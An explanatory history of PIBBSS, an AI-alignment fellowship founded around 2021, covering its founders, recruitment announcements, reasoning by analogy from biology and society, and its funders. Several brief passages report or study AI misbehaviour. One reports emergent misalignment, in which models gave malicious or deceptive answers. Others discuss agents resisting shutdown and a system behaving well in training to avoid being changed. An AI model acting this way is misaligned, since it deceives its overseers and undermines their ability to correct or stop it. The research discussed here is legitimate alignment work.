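# The founding of PIBBSS and its first fellowship, 2021 to 2022

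## Who started PIBBSS, when, and how it was announced

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines to work on the safety of artificial intelligence. It began as a summer fellowship. In the summer of 2022, people with research training in fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and philosophy worked for about three months with mentors already doing research on AI alignment. The organisers thought these fields had learned a good deal about how intelligent behaviour arises in animals, brains and societies, and they wanted to apply that knowledge to AI. PIBBSS later became an organisation, now also called Principles of Intelligence, and the fellowship continues. A 2026 call, *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, was for a first winter round in Cape Town from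 November 2026 to February 2027.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. This is hard because developers do not write out a modern AI system's behaviour rule by rule. They train it, adjusting it automatically and repeatedly until its outputs score well on some measure. A system can score well without acquiring the aim its developers intended, and they may discover this only when it meets a situation that the training did not cover. Training can also have unintended effects. A paper abstract on Megha Srivastava's Stanford profile describes "emergent misalignment", in which narrow interventions on language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, led to much broader bad behaviour. In as many as half of cases, the models produced malicious advice, deceptive answers or claims that AI should enslave humans. That work came years after PIBBSS started. In 2021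 alignment researchers had less to observe, and much of their writing was about AI systems that did not exist yet.

Much of that writing appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. Anyone can join. *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a standing post for small remarks, invites newcomers to introduce themselves and directs them to a collection of older posts on the site's core ideas. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for more technical work, and authors often publish the same post on both. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a neighbouring movement, effective altruism, whose members try to find out how money and working time can do the most good. Many of them rank advanced AI among the largest risks to humanity.

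The organisers announced the fellowship on all three sites. The alignment researchers who would serve as mentors and propose the projects were likely to be reading these forums already. But the forums were a less obvious place to find fellows, since an ecologist or a legal theorist with no prior interest in AI had little reason to visit them. Much of the later publicity looks like an effort to reach such people through the forums' readers.

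### The founders and the organising team

Nora Ammann is the only person who calls herself a founder of PIBBSS. When she stepped down as director in 2024, she wrote in *New Executive Team & Board* that she was leaving "after co-founding and leading PIBBSS since 2021". She also calls herself its "co-founder and head" in the Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, a first-person profile written while she led PIBBSS. There she describes her background as complex systems studies (the study of how many interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part explains), philosophy of science and political philosophy. She lists no degrees or earlier employers. She mentions an affiliation with the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague, though she may have joined it after PIBBSS began.

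Before the call for applications, Ammann published several posts on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that effective altruists drew on too narrow a range of academic knowledge. One post lists, under ten headings, fields that might have something to offer alignment research, including evolutionary biology, linguistics, neuroscience, political economy, information theory, cybernetics and the theory of organisations. Ammann warned that the selection leaned towards fields she happened to have come across. It reads like a first draft of the fellowship's recruitment list, and several of its fields reappear in the later call.

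Ammann does not name any other co-founder in either place. The best candidate is TJ, whom the introductory post of December 2021 lists with her as an organiser. According to the Foresight Institute's *TJ (Tushita Jha)*, TJ had a background in software engineering and was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied large-scale risks and has since closed. TJ's research there was on ethical and evolutionary aspects of AI progress and on the value alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system acceptable values. Ammann wrote in a September 2022 job advertisement that "TJ and Nora" had run that year's fellowship.

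Only Stackforce, a recruitment site that seems to assemble its profiles by machine, describes TJ as a co-founder. Its profile lists TJ as "Co-Founder and Research Program Coordinator" from October 2021 to September 2022. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Adam Shimi, who wrote the introductory post, credited its ideas and arguments to Ammann and TJ jointly, and TJ helped run the programme. It would be a little odd if TJ had done both but had no part in founding it. TJ was certainly an organiser of the first fellowship and probably a co-founder of PIBBSS.

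Anna Gajdova and Cara Selvarajah were also on the organising team. Ammann and her co-author thanked them as fellow organisers in their account of the first year. At the time, Gajdova publicly announced the referral scheme described below, answered questions about it and gave out an email address at the programme's domain. No source names either of them as a founder.

Shimi, whose name appears at the top of the post that introduced PIBBSS, stated plainly that he was not an organiser and was only helping with the writing. He was an alignment researcher who had written about the field's methods. The organisers later thanked him among some thirty contributors.

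### The announcements, December 2021 to January 2022

Shimi's introductory post is the earliest announcement. It is dated 18 December 2021 on LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page, and it also ran on the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the post is an argument for using analogies with natural and social systems in alignment research, and the fellowship's terms come near the end. Fellows would have graduate-level research experience or the equivalent, and would work full time between June and August 2022 for $3,000 a month. They could live anywhere or join a local residency, and would meet their mentors at two retreats in Europe.

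Shimi addressed both the alignment researchers who might propose a project and the outside experts who might carry it out. He preferred to name kinds of systems rather than academic disciplines, because several disciplines may study the same system. His tentative list consisted of evolution and ecology, brains, languages and media, social structures and institutions, and engines. Four sample projects gave a better idea of who might apply, drawing on systems ecology, evolutionary biology, sociolinguistics and cognitive science.

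The post has 62 points and five comments on LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down. For comparison, a research post that Adam Shai published under the same heading in 2024 has 437 points. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who worked in behaviour science doubted that they were suited to the fellowship, then offered several ideas from their own field, and was told that maybe they should apply. This small exchange shows the difficulty the organisers faced, because someone with relevant expertise had found the post and still thought the programme was for other people.

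Ammann's own call for applications, *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, was much shorter than Shimi's post and easier to forward. It linked to his post of 18 December and advertised an online question session for 12 January 2022, so it must have been published between those dates. It listed the disciplines by their ordinary names: evolutionary biology, ecology, cognitive science, neuroscience, linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies, followed by "And more". Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from that of its particles, is the only physical science among the ten. Ammann said the fellowship would last 10 to 12 weeks, where Shimi had written 12, and mentioned a grant and three partner bodies. She also asked readers to tell people who might want to apply.

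The deadline in that call was 16 January 2022. The organisers moved it to 23 January, and Ammann put the new date in the call's title but left the old one in the text. On 17 January, Gajdova (2022) announced the extension in *PIBBSS Fellowship*, along with a bounty for referrals. Anyone who referred a successful applicant would get 500 dollars, and a referral that led only to an interview would earn 100 dollars. The referrer had to be either the first person to tell the applicant about the fellowship or the main reason they applied. Referrals made before the announcement also counted.

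Gajdova wrote for readers who would not apply but might know an anthropologist or economist who would. Her list of disciplines is nearly the same as Ammann's, with social anthropology added. She expected the typical bounty to go to someone who simply told a friend about the fellowship. One reader, Peter Slattery, asked whether a small team could share one place, with one person working half time and two others quarter time. She declined because each fellow had to commit nearly full time.

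It is hard to tell whether the extension and the bounty mean that applications had been disappointing, since organisers extend deadlines for many reasons and Gajdova gave none. The bounty does show that they were willing to pay to reach people beyond their own circle. She expected to interview 20 to 40 applicants and accept 5 to 15. If all of them had come through referrals, the scheme would have cost about 10,000 dollars at the upper end, or a little over three monthly stipends.

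The organisers also sent a notice to at least one audience outside the forums, a computational biology mailing list. It already included the 23 January deadline, so it probably dates from the middle of the month. The notice was a shortened version of Ammann's call, apparently adapted for biologists. It listed social biology, evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics and sociology. Social biology, listed first, was not in Ammann's call, and the notice omitted legal theory, political economy and media studies. It mentioned the partner bodies but not the grant or the bounty.

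These announcements are good evidence of what the organisers intended and who was speaking for the programme in which week. People wrote them at the time, for readers who would act on them, and had no reason to get a deadline wrong. They are a poor guide to what came afterwards. Gajdova's upper estimate was 15 fellows, but the organisers took 20. About five of those were philosophers, the largest group by the organisers' own count, although none of the four announcements listed philosophy among the wanted fields. The announcements also give no evidence of whether the mentoring was any good.

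### 2021 or 2022

The founding date can be confusing because the name PIBBSS has referred to more than one thing. In December 2021 Shimi used it for a summer fellowship. By 19 August 2022 Ammann was calling it an "initiative" for transferring knowledge to AI alignment from fields that study natural systems, in a short definition she last edited that day, which appears on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page. In September she advertised for someone to run a second fellowship, and by then the organisers meant to continue what had begun as a project for one summer.

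The initiative dates from 2021. Ammann wrote the phrase "since 2021" three years later, but the introductory post supports that date. By 18 December 2021 the fellowship already had a name, two organisers, a website and a grant, so the work must have begun some time earlier. The Stackforce profile lists TJ as starting in October 2021, which is plausible, but the profile is weak evidence for the exact month.

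"Founded in 2022" can still be accurate if it refers to when the first fellowship was held. The organisers selected the fellows in early 2022, and the first cohort worked from about mid-June to early September. More loosely, PIBBSS could be said to have become a lasting organisation that year, because Ammann began hiring for a second round. Its founding could also be dated from its legal registration, but Ammann gives no date for that when she writes that she led PIBBSS from 2021. For most purposes, it is safest to say that Ammann co-founded PIBBSS in 2021, almost certainly with TJ, and that its first fellowship ran in the summer of 2022.

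## The gap the founders saw in alignment research

The case for PIBBSS started from the difficulty of getting evidence about future AI systems. Scientists test the predictions of their explanations, and engineers build something, see how it fails and build it again. Both need the thing they are studying, or at least traces of it, but in 2021 the AI systems that most worried alignment researchers did not exist. Shimi had earlier compared the researchers' task to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, when nobody can collect data on it or try a drug. Ammann called this the problem of epistemic access, meaning the ability to observe and test the thing one wants to understand.

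She later added that people may not want to learn by trial and error from a very powerful system even once they have one, because the trials could do harm. She made this point in The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, a podcast interview recorded after a grant round in autumn 2023.

Shimi opened the introductory post with a book about aliens by the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum. Kershenbaum had no aliens to study, so he asked what natural selection would require of any living thing. He concluded that one can say more about how aliens would behave than about how they would look, because function depends less on the details of the environment than form does. Shimi thought alignment researchers could do something similar. They could not observe advanced AI, but they could observe evolution, brains, languages and institutions, which also adapt, learn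 or pursue goals in some sense.

### Three research strategies

In a 2022 post, Ammann described all possible kinds of intelligent behaviour as a largely unmapped space, and sorted approaches to alignment research by how researchers map it.

Tinkering means experimenting on current machine learning systems, finding out how they fail and trying to fix them. It assumes that future AI will resemble current systems enough for the lessons to carry over. Prosaic alignment, the research of people who expect developers to reach advanced AI by extending current methods, is mostly tinkering. Ammann thought most of what people call AI safety research was tinkering too.

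Researchers who use idealisation start from theories of perfect reasoning, such as decision theory, and work out what an agent would do as it approached that ideal. One well-known argument of this kind is that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers using this approach assume that very capable AI will act much like an ideal agent, or at least that the ideal is a good first approximation. Much of agent foundations, the theoretical study of agency, goals and optimisation, works this way. Ammann thought the weakness of idealisation was that its claims were hard to check against observation.

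She called the remaining strategy intelligence-in-the-wild. Researchers study intelligent behaviour in animals, brains and societies, and try to learn about future AI from it. They can observe these systems directly, but must assume that similar principles govern future AI. Each strategy uses a substitute for the future AI that researchers can't yet study, and fails if the substitute differs from it in the respect that matters.

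Ammann thought intelligence-in-the-wild was the rarest of the three. This was an informed impression, since she gave a few examples but no count, and she allowed that some research programmes mix strategies. She also published the scheme after the fellowship was announced, so it may be neater than the founders' thinking was in 2021. Still, it became the standard account. *Announcing the 2023 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* (Ammann and Nesic, 2023) invited applications for the second round and referred readers to that part of her post for the "epistemic bet" PIBBSS wanted to foster.

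### The assumption of shared principles

Intelligence-in-the-wild works only if intelligent behaviour follows similar principles in different systems, such as brains, markets and computers. Ammann said it was enough for this to be "mostly" true. She expected some features to depend on a system's material or scale, and thought researchers would learn from finding out which ones.

In a follow-up post, Ammann took a test for analogies from Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon had pointed out that electricity from a nuclear station and from a windmill follows the same equations, so you can predict what the current will do in a house without knowing where it came from. By this test, an analogy between two systems is usable if they do the same job and if what matters about that job depends on how their parts are organised and hardly at all on what the parts are made of.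 Ammann believed that intelligent behaviour meets this test.

This is the boldest step in the argument. Physicists have tested equations for electricity, but nobody has equivalent equations for intelligence. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, found little agreement within or between disciplines even on how to characterise it. He proposed a definition in terms of behaviour that might connect the disciplines. Ammann similarly tended to speak of "intelligent behaviour", but on the podcast she offered no definition of her own and said she was looking for similarities and differences between systems. Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research cluster with far more resources, works from much the same assumption. Its *Research Program* describes bringing all its disciplines together in one building to look for "yet undiscovered" regularities. The assumption is a respectable hypothesis,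 but the fellowship relied on it well before anyone had confirmed it.

Ammann saw three uses for analogy, some of which need a closer match than others. The least demanding is to suggest a question, since a question can be good even if the comparison behind it is bad. A somewhat more demanding use is to take a well-understood system as a hint about where to look in a poorly understood one. The most ambitious is to borrow designs and warnings. Her example was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise hard for it. She asked why markets do not succumb to it completely, and whether economic policies against monopoly could suggest ways to make machine learning systems more robust.

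Shimi listed examples of alignment researchers already reasoning like this. One was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. The paper raised the concern that training, which searches for a good model, may produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the training rewarded. It used evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, but it produced humans, who plan and pursue many other things and sometimes use contraception.

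Shimi's other examples included the work of Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who uses neuroscience to think about how an AI system might acquire values. Byrnes takes the comparison more literally, because he thinks the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, might work rather like a brain. In that case, neuroscientists are already studying something similar to AGI. But much of what he has taken from neuroscience may not apply if he is wrong, whereas Hubinger and his co-authors would still have an argument without the comparison to evolution. Both examples show that alignment researchers found analogies productive, but Shimi chose them as successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such analogies mislead.

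### What it takes to move knowledge between fields

On 12 July 2021, five months before the fellowship was announced, Ammann named two kinds of work that this would involve. Writing as nora (2021) in *nora's Quick takes*, a page of short notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, she defined one of them, domain scanning, as searching other bodies of knowledge for ideas or methods useful to a given problem. The source domain is the field that supplies the idea, and the target domain is the field or problem it should inform.

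Ammann's example was an economist who studies growth and chooses between two standard models. Both assume that agents are rational and alike, and that the economy is in equilibrium. Complexity economists drop these assumptions, drawing on physics and psychology, but the first economist may never think to look beyond the two models. Ammann thought such narrowness was especially risky in a field as young as alignment, whose researchers could settle too early on one way of posing the problem.

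Epistemic translation means making one field's knowledge understandable and usable in another without distorting it. The translator has to understand the source field, work out which parts are relevant to the target field, and put them in a form that people there can build on. Ammann thought formalisation was the main obstacle to translating between technical and non-technical fields. A computer scientist, for example, may know that philosophers have argued about justice in great depth but be unable to use any of their arguments in a program.

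Shimi turned this into five requirements for a sound analogy. Somebody has to:

1. understand the other field in detail;
2. understand alignment in detail;
3. spot the powerful ideas in the other field that resemble something in alignment;
4. think the analogy through far enough to check that it holds and says something significant;
5. find out where it breaks, and what can be learned from the break.

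At the time, alignment researchers had to do all five themselves. Shimi thought Byrnes was the exception because he had more or less learned neuroscience for his research, and that most of the others did not have the time. They missed useful analogies, set them aside or explored them badly. Most outside experts had never heard of alignment, it was hard to learn from outside computer science, and nothing in their careers rewarded the effort. Ammann had given a similar explanation in July, comparing research to a market that undersupplies interdisciplinary work because academics are safer on topics their colleagues already value and talking across disciplines takes time. Neither offered data for these explanations, though they are plausible.

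The fellowship addressed this by pairing a mentor who knew alignment with a fellow who knew the other field. Together they could meet the first two requirements on the first day and spend the summer on the remaining three. Letting mentors choose the projects also gave the organisers a rough way to judge quality. They could not tell in advance which analogies were deep, so they took a mentor's willingness to spend time on one as a sign that it was promising.

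Having mentors choose the projects fits a little awkwardly with the diagnosis. If alignment researchers were missing analogies because they did not know other fields, they were not well placed to choose the best projects from those fields. Mentors can ask for help with ideas they have already partly formed, but domain scanning is meant to find ideas that nobody in the target domain has had. Mentor-led selection probably kept out some surprising projects along with the irrelevant ones. Shimi did leave the list of source domains open, and on a generous reading the mentors' proposals were only starting points.

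### A sample project: robustness in evolution and in training

One of the proposals at the end of the introductory post, which Shimi credited to TJ, drew on evolutionary biology. Living things are robust, meaning they keep working despite mutations and changes in their surroundings. One explanation is that natural selection favours robustness, since fragile organisms do worse when something disturbs them. The other is that robust designs are common. Suppose nine in ten workable designs within reach are robust. A search that stops at a random one will then end at a robust design nine times in ten, even if selection never favoured robustness itself. The proposal's term for regions where robust designs are common was "basins of robustness".

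A fellow on this project would ask how biologists tell the two explanations apart, and whether they have any structural reason to think the basins are large. The fellow would then try to turn the answers into a mathematical model of search. The model would be relevant to the mentor's problem because training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of its internal numbers. Alignment researchers would like this search to end in a region where the system keeps behaving well under disturbance and stays corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off.

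The distinction between the two explanations might transfer, because they point to different work. If safe and robust settings are common, ordinary training may reach them fairly easily, and the urgent job is to find out how common they are. If robustness has to come from selection, developers will need to disturb the system on purpose during training and reward it for staying safe. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, a LessWrong post, describes a related hopeful scenario in which "good basins" exist, developers learn to steer training into them, and the method tolerates some error.

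The analogy could fail in several ways. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and natural selection works on a population, whereas the usual training method calculates which small change will improve a single network's score and then makes that change. This directed search can reach rare regions and miss common ones, so the size of a basin may matter less than it does in biology. "Robust" also changes its meaning. An organism that survives a change to its genes resembles a network that still works after a small change to its numbers, but the network might behave terribly on an unfamiliar task, and that bad behaviour can also persist when its numbers change slightly.

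Another difference is that mutations don't plan, whereas a capable AI system might behave well during training to avoid being changed. The biology of robustness doesn't cover that case. The hopeful scenario in *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* treats the difficulty as one of navigation, not defence against an intelligent attacker. A project that ended with this list of differences could still be worth a summer's stipend, because a fellow who found that the biologists' argument depended on mutations being random would know which fact about training to check next.

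### Objections to reasoning by analogy

Shimi included a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why. The first danger Shimi listed was shallow analogies, which are useless at best and confusing at worst. The example was a criticism that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had published earlier that month. Some forecasters had tried to estimate when AI would match people from the amount of computation that a human brain performs, or that evolution used to produce one. Yudkowsky objected that AI systems would not use computation the way brains do, so the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount an AI system needs. In Simon's terms, the forecasters had matched a detail of how the brain is built, when the useful comparison was between the jobs that brains and computers do. The objection is strong against such numerical forecasts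 but weaker against an analogy that only suggests a mechanism to look for.

Shimi answered that the fellow would know enough to expose a shallow comparison, the mentor would catch mistakes about AI, and their wider research communities would scrutinize the work further. This is plausible but incomplete, since a fellow and a mentor who have both spent a summer on an analogy are less impartial about it than outsiders would be.

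Shimi answered the worry that people would waste months on bad analogies by saying that mentors would select the projects, and that a few successes could make up for many failures. That is a reasonable way to think about exploratory research, although it makes the programme hard to judge from a single cohort. The last worry was that researchers from different fields would misunderstand one another. Shimi conceded the difficulty and said the fellowship was partly meant to find out how bad it was. In the notes she posted as nora, Ammann had listed earlier attempts to cross disciplines, including the Santa Fe Institute and cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), and said she had no time to examine how they had fared. David Manheim replied that cybernetics had largely faded as a separate field after narrower disciplines absorbed it. He recommended the example of RAND,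 an American research institute, because he thought its focus on concrete problems made the mixture of disciplines work. The fellowship required each fellow to have a specific project, which is at least in that spirit.

In posts from 2022 and 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that the evolution analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's learning machinery, and a person's values then form over a lifetime of learning. Training adjusts a network directly, so Pope thought it was closer to a person's lifetime of learning, and that the gap between human goals and genetic fitness told us little about AI. Byrnes had made a related case against the analogy in 2021, so Shimi's list of successes included a critic of another item on the list. A defender can answer that *Risks from Learned Optimization* needs evolution only to prove that a search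 can produce a searcher with different goals, and one case is enough for that. I find this answer convincing as a proof of possibility, but it doesn't show how likely the same outcome is in AI.

Ammann told the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that one should always be suspicious of single analogies, and that confidence should come from several that rest on different assumptions and still agree. This helps only if the analogies can fail independently. Brains, ecosystems and languages all took shape through long histories of variation and selection on Earth, so analogies with them could agree on something that does not hold for AI. Values may be an example. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, predicts that AGI agents will differ so much from humans that the two will typically lack a common framework for agreeing on values, much as humans and other animals lack one. This prediction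 itself relies on an analogy with animals, which suggests that it is hard to discuss future AI without analogies.

The premise that researchers lack access to the systems that concern them is now only partly true. They can experiment directly on capable AI agents, and testing rather than analogy revealed the emergent misalignment described earlier. But more powerful systems are still to come, and some tests of them could be dangerous. Koralus (2026) observes in *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture* that engineering came first in today's language models, that studies of how they relate to probabilistic inference came afterwards, and that AI has become independent of cognitive science. Developers evidently did not need the principles of natural intelligence to build these systems, which favours tinkering. They may still need help understanding what they have built, and Ammann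 had already suggested on the podcast that neuroscientists' methods for studying brains could help people see inside current networks. PIBBSS has kept its original idea while widening its search. *Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* still invited mostly people who study complex and intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems, but also mathematicians, philosophers and engineers.

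## The first funders, hosts and partners

The earliest known money for the fellowship came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF is part of EA Funds, which collects donations within the effective altruism movement. The LTFF's managers, some of them alignment researchers, choose the projects. *December 2021*, the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the fund's grants for the second half of that year, lists $305,000 for "EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship". This was the largest grant the report describes, and about a seventh of the $2.1 million the fund gave out in that period.

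### Hubinger's assessment

Evan Hubinger evaluated the application. He was likely to be sympathetic because he had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Shimi held up as a model of reasoning from evolution to AI. Hubinger's own example of a PIBBSS project was also about the connections between evolution and AI safety.

Hubinger wrote that he funded the fellowship primarily because the organisers had found a strong group of alignment researchers who were keen to be mentors. He gave no opinion on the organisers' theory that intelligent behaviour follows similar principles in brains, markets and computers. The grant is not a separate check on that theory, because the organisers also relied on the mentors' judgement when they let them choose the projects. It does show that by late 2021 they had mentors good enough to persuade someone who knew the field well.

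Hubinger's main reservation was that the fellows "might not stick around" and keep doing good safety work afterwards. The programme was aimed at people with strong training in other disciplines but not necessarily much background in effective altruism or AI safety. His worry was reasonable, because an ecologist or a legal theorist usually has a career to return to in September and, as Shimi had pointed out, nothing in that career rewards work on alignment.

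Hubinger recommended the money anyway because he thought alignment research badly needed such people, and because the fund would at least learn how well it could keep them. The grant was therefore partly an experiment, but he did not specify how many fellows would have to stay, for how long, or what would count as staying.

The write-up is fairly good evidence of his reasons, but the fund published it some time after the decision, in a report whose entries Bergal admitted were shorter than usual. The fund also shows its reports to grantees before publishing them, which might tempt a writer to soften criticism, so any reservation left in the published version was probably real.

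The people involved also knew one another's work. In the same round, Hubinger evaluated a grant of $17,355 to Shimi for independent alignment research, and David Manheim, who had replied to Ammann's notes, received $70,000 to continue work on biological risks and policy. The field was small, so the fund could judge people it already knew something about. But nobody from the fields PIBBSS wanted to recruit from was among the report's four authors to assess the idea.

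### The second grant and the cost of a fellow

In June 2022, as the first fellows were starting, the fund decided to give more. Its next report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $180,200 so that the fellowship could take more fellows than planned and hold a local residency, where fellows could work in one place. A third-party list of grants has $180,000 in July, with Effective Altruism Geneva as the recipient. The fund's own figure is the better one. The dates may differ only because the money was paid a month after the decision.

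The organisers had selected the fellows earlier in the year, so they had probably committed to a larger cohort before they had the money for it. They may have had an informal assurance or other income to fall back on.

If both grants went entirely to the first cohort, the fellowship cost $485,200 for 20 fellows, or $24,260 each. At $3,000 a month for three months, stipends would come to $180,000, about 37 per cent of the total. The remaining $305,200 would have had to cover two retreats, the residency, travel, the organisers' pay and the referral bounties. These figures are based on grants received because no accounts of actual spending are public, and the organisers may have had other income. The fund also made at least one separate related grant, giving a fellow, Josiah Lopez-Wild, $2,500 in May 2022 for a computer to use in the fellowship and for machine learning.

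A later grant gives a rough idea of how the June money was divided. In March 2023 the fund gave PIBBSS $100,000 for six additional fellows, or about $16,700 each. If the organisers had originally budgeted for 15 fellows, the upper end of the range Gajdova announced in January 2022, five more would have cost about $83,000 at that rate. That would have left a little over half of the June grant for the residency. If they had originally budgeted for ten, almost all of the grant would have gone on fellows.

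Hubinger worried about retention, which affects how much the fund paid for each fellow who stayed in alignment research. That would be about $48,500 if ten of the 20 stayed, and about $97,000 if only five did. In the December round, the fund had recommended $50,000 for six months of research by John Wentworth, an established alignment researcher, so the higher figure is about what a year of his research would cost at that rate. Whether that is a good price depends on what the fellows who stayed went on to do, and on how many of them would have entered the field without PIBBSS.

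### Fiscal hosts and partner bodies

PIBBSS does not seem to have had its own legal entity in 2021 or 2022. Small projects in this position often use a fiscal host, an existing organisation that receives and administers money for them. The wording "EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship" suggests that EA Switzerland, a national effective altruism group, was the fiscal host for the December grant.

The recipient of the June grant is less clear because the fund's table lists grants by applicant, in this case Ammann, and applicants did not necessarily receive the money. The same table lists a large grant for SERI MATS, another alignment programme, under one of its organisers, Victor Warlop. Ammann probably applied on behalf of the fellowship, and the money could well have gone to Effective Altruism Geneva, which the third-party list names as the recipient.

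It is unclear how EA Switzerland and Effective Altruism Geneva were related. They may have been a national group and a local one that shared an account, or one association with two names. Either would explain why two grants to the same summer programme appear under different Swiss recipients. Both grants seem to have passed through an effective altruism group, and no university or research institute appears as a recipient.

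In its call for applications, PIBBSS named three partners: Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study in Prague, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. PIBBSS described the fellowship as organised "in partnership" with them, which could mean that they provided staff time, office space, advice or just permission to use their names.

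The Swiss initiative, usually called CHERI, also ran a summer programme. In May 2022 the LTFF gave it $134,532 for student stipends for that year's summer residence, so it was dealing with many of the same practical problems as PIBBSS at the same time. It could have advised PIBBSS on running a residency or helped with recruitment, but there is no direct evidence of either.

The Stanford initiative was a university body. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant assessments for a few large donors, lists Stanford University as the charity that received $125,000 for it in 2020. SERI MATS, which has the initiative's initials in its name, paired new alignment researchers with established ones for eight weeks. Hubinger was one of the mentors, and the LTFF gave the programme $316,000 in June 2022, the same month as the second PIBBSS grant.

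Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the SERI MATS grant, recalled that junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research when SERI MATS began. PIBBSS faced the same shortage, but it looked for experts in other subjects who might never have considered alignment research, while SERI MATS took people who already wanted to become alignment researchers. Hubinger's doubt about retention therefore applied more strongly to PIBBSS.

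Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences jointly run the Center for Theoretical Study, an institute for advanced study. It suited an interdisciplinary programme, and of the three partners it had the clearest later connection with PIBBSS. PIBBSS came to share a fiscal host in Prague with the university's Alignment of Complex Systems research group, which Ammann mentions in her Foresight Institute profile.

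### From a summer project to an organisation

After the first summer, PIBBSS found two more funders. One was Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that gives away money mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It recommended $239,000 for a summer fellowship for academics. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) dates the grant to March 2023. The other funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

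| Date | Funder | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | Six additional fellows |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 | General support |
| April 2025 | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | $1,686,290 | Summer fellowship |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000, plus a matching pledge of $994,000 | General support |
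| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $82,000, plus a matching pledge of $482,000 | General support |

A donor pays a matching pledge only if the organisation raises funds elsewhere, so the last two rows do not show how much PIBBSS received. The 2025 Good Ventures figure combines three grants and is about three and a half times what the LTFF gave for the first summer. The known grants of 2023 total $525,000, only slightly more than the LTFF gave for that summer.

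The LTFF's grant of March 2023 is probably the best sign of what the original funder thought after the first cohort. The fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022, when less money was available, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28 per cent of its grants from earlier that year would have failed the new one. That PIBBSS met it is mildly encouraging, but the grant has only a one-line entry in the report, which Hubinger did not help write, so it is hard to tell whether anyone had returned to his question about retention.

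The three funders overlapped a good deal, so their support did not amount to three independent votes of confidence. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022, and Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, worked there. Tallinn had given the LTFF $1,417,000 in the second half of 2021, about the time of the first PIBBSS grant. Each fund made its own decisions, but the donors who supported PIBBSS directly from 2023 had already been supporting the LTFF, its first funder.

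Open Philanthropy classed its 2023 grant as support for growing the community working on global catastrophic risks, and the 2025 funding had a similar label. Like Hubinger, it seems to have valued the fellowship largely as a way to bring people into the field. On that view, a project with disappointing results could still be worth funding if the fellow stayed in the field.

By this time PIBBSS had a new fiscal host, the Prague association Epistea, which received the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 grant on its behalf. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, Jan Kulveit and a small group founded it in 2019 to work on rationality, and in 2022 he and Irena Kotíková turned it into an umbrella for other projects. Epistea managed payments and accounts, booked travel, helped with visas and organised events. It also supported the research group Ammann was affiliated with. It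 had no institutional funding and depended partly on fees from the projects it served, so some of the money for PIBBSS may have helped pay Epistea's running costs.

Ammann stepped down as director in 2024 to join the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, as a technical specialist in its programme on safeguarded AI. She announced that Dušan Nešić and Lucas Teixeira would take over together. Nešić had run operations for about two years and kept that job. Teixeira, who had joined as research manager just over eight months earlier, now led the research, which by then included work by longer-term affiliates as well as summer fellows.

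PIBBSS also set up a board to support the transition. Ammann, the departing director, joined it with Tan Zhi Xuan, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Goldhaber and Gabriel Weil, a law professor and former fellow. With her and a former fellow as members, the board was well placed to continue the programme in the same spirit, but less obviously suited to asking whether the original idea had been right.

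The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants named the receiving charity as Epistea in 2023 and as Principles of Intelligence in 2025. PIBBSS had therefore acquired its own legal entity by then, though the list does not give the country of registration. In a notice with deadlines in January 2026, the organisation called itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and added "formerly PIBBSS", but it still called its summer programme the PIBBSS Fellowship. *apply to the inaugural pibbss winter research fellowship* sends applicants to a PrincInt website but gives an email address at the old PIBBSS domain.

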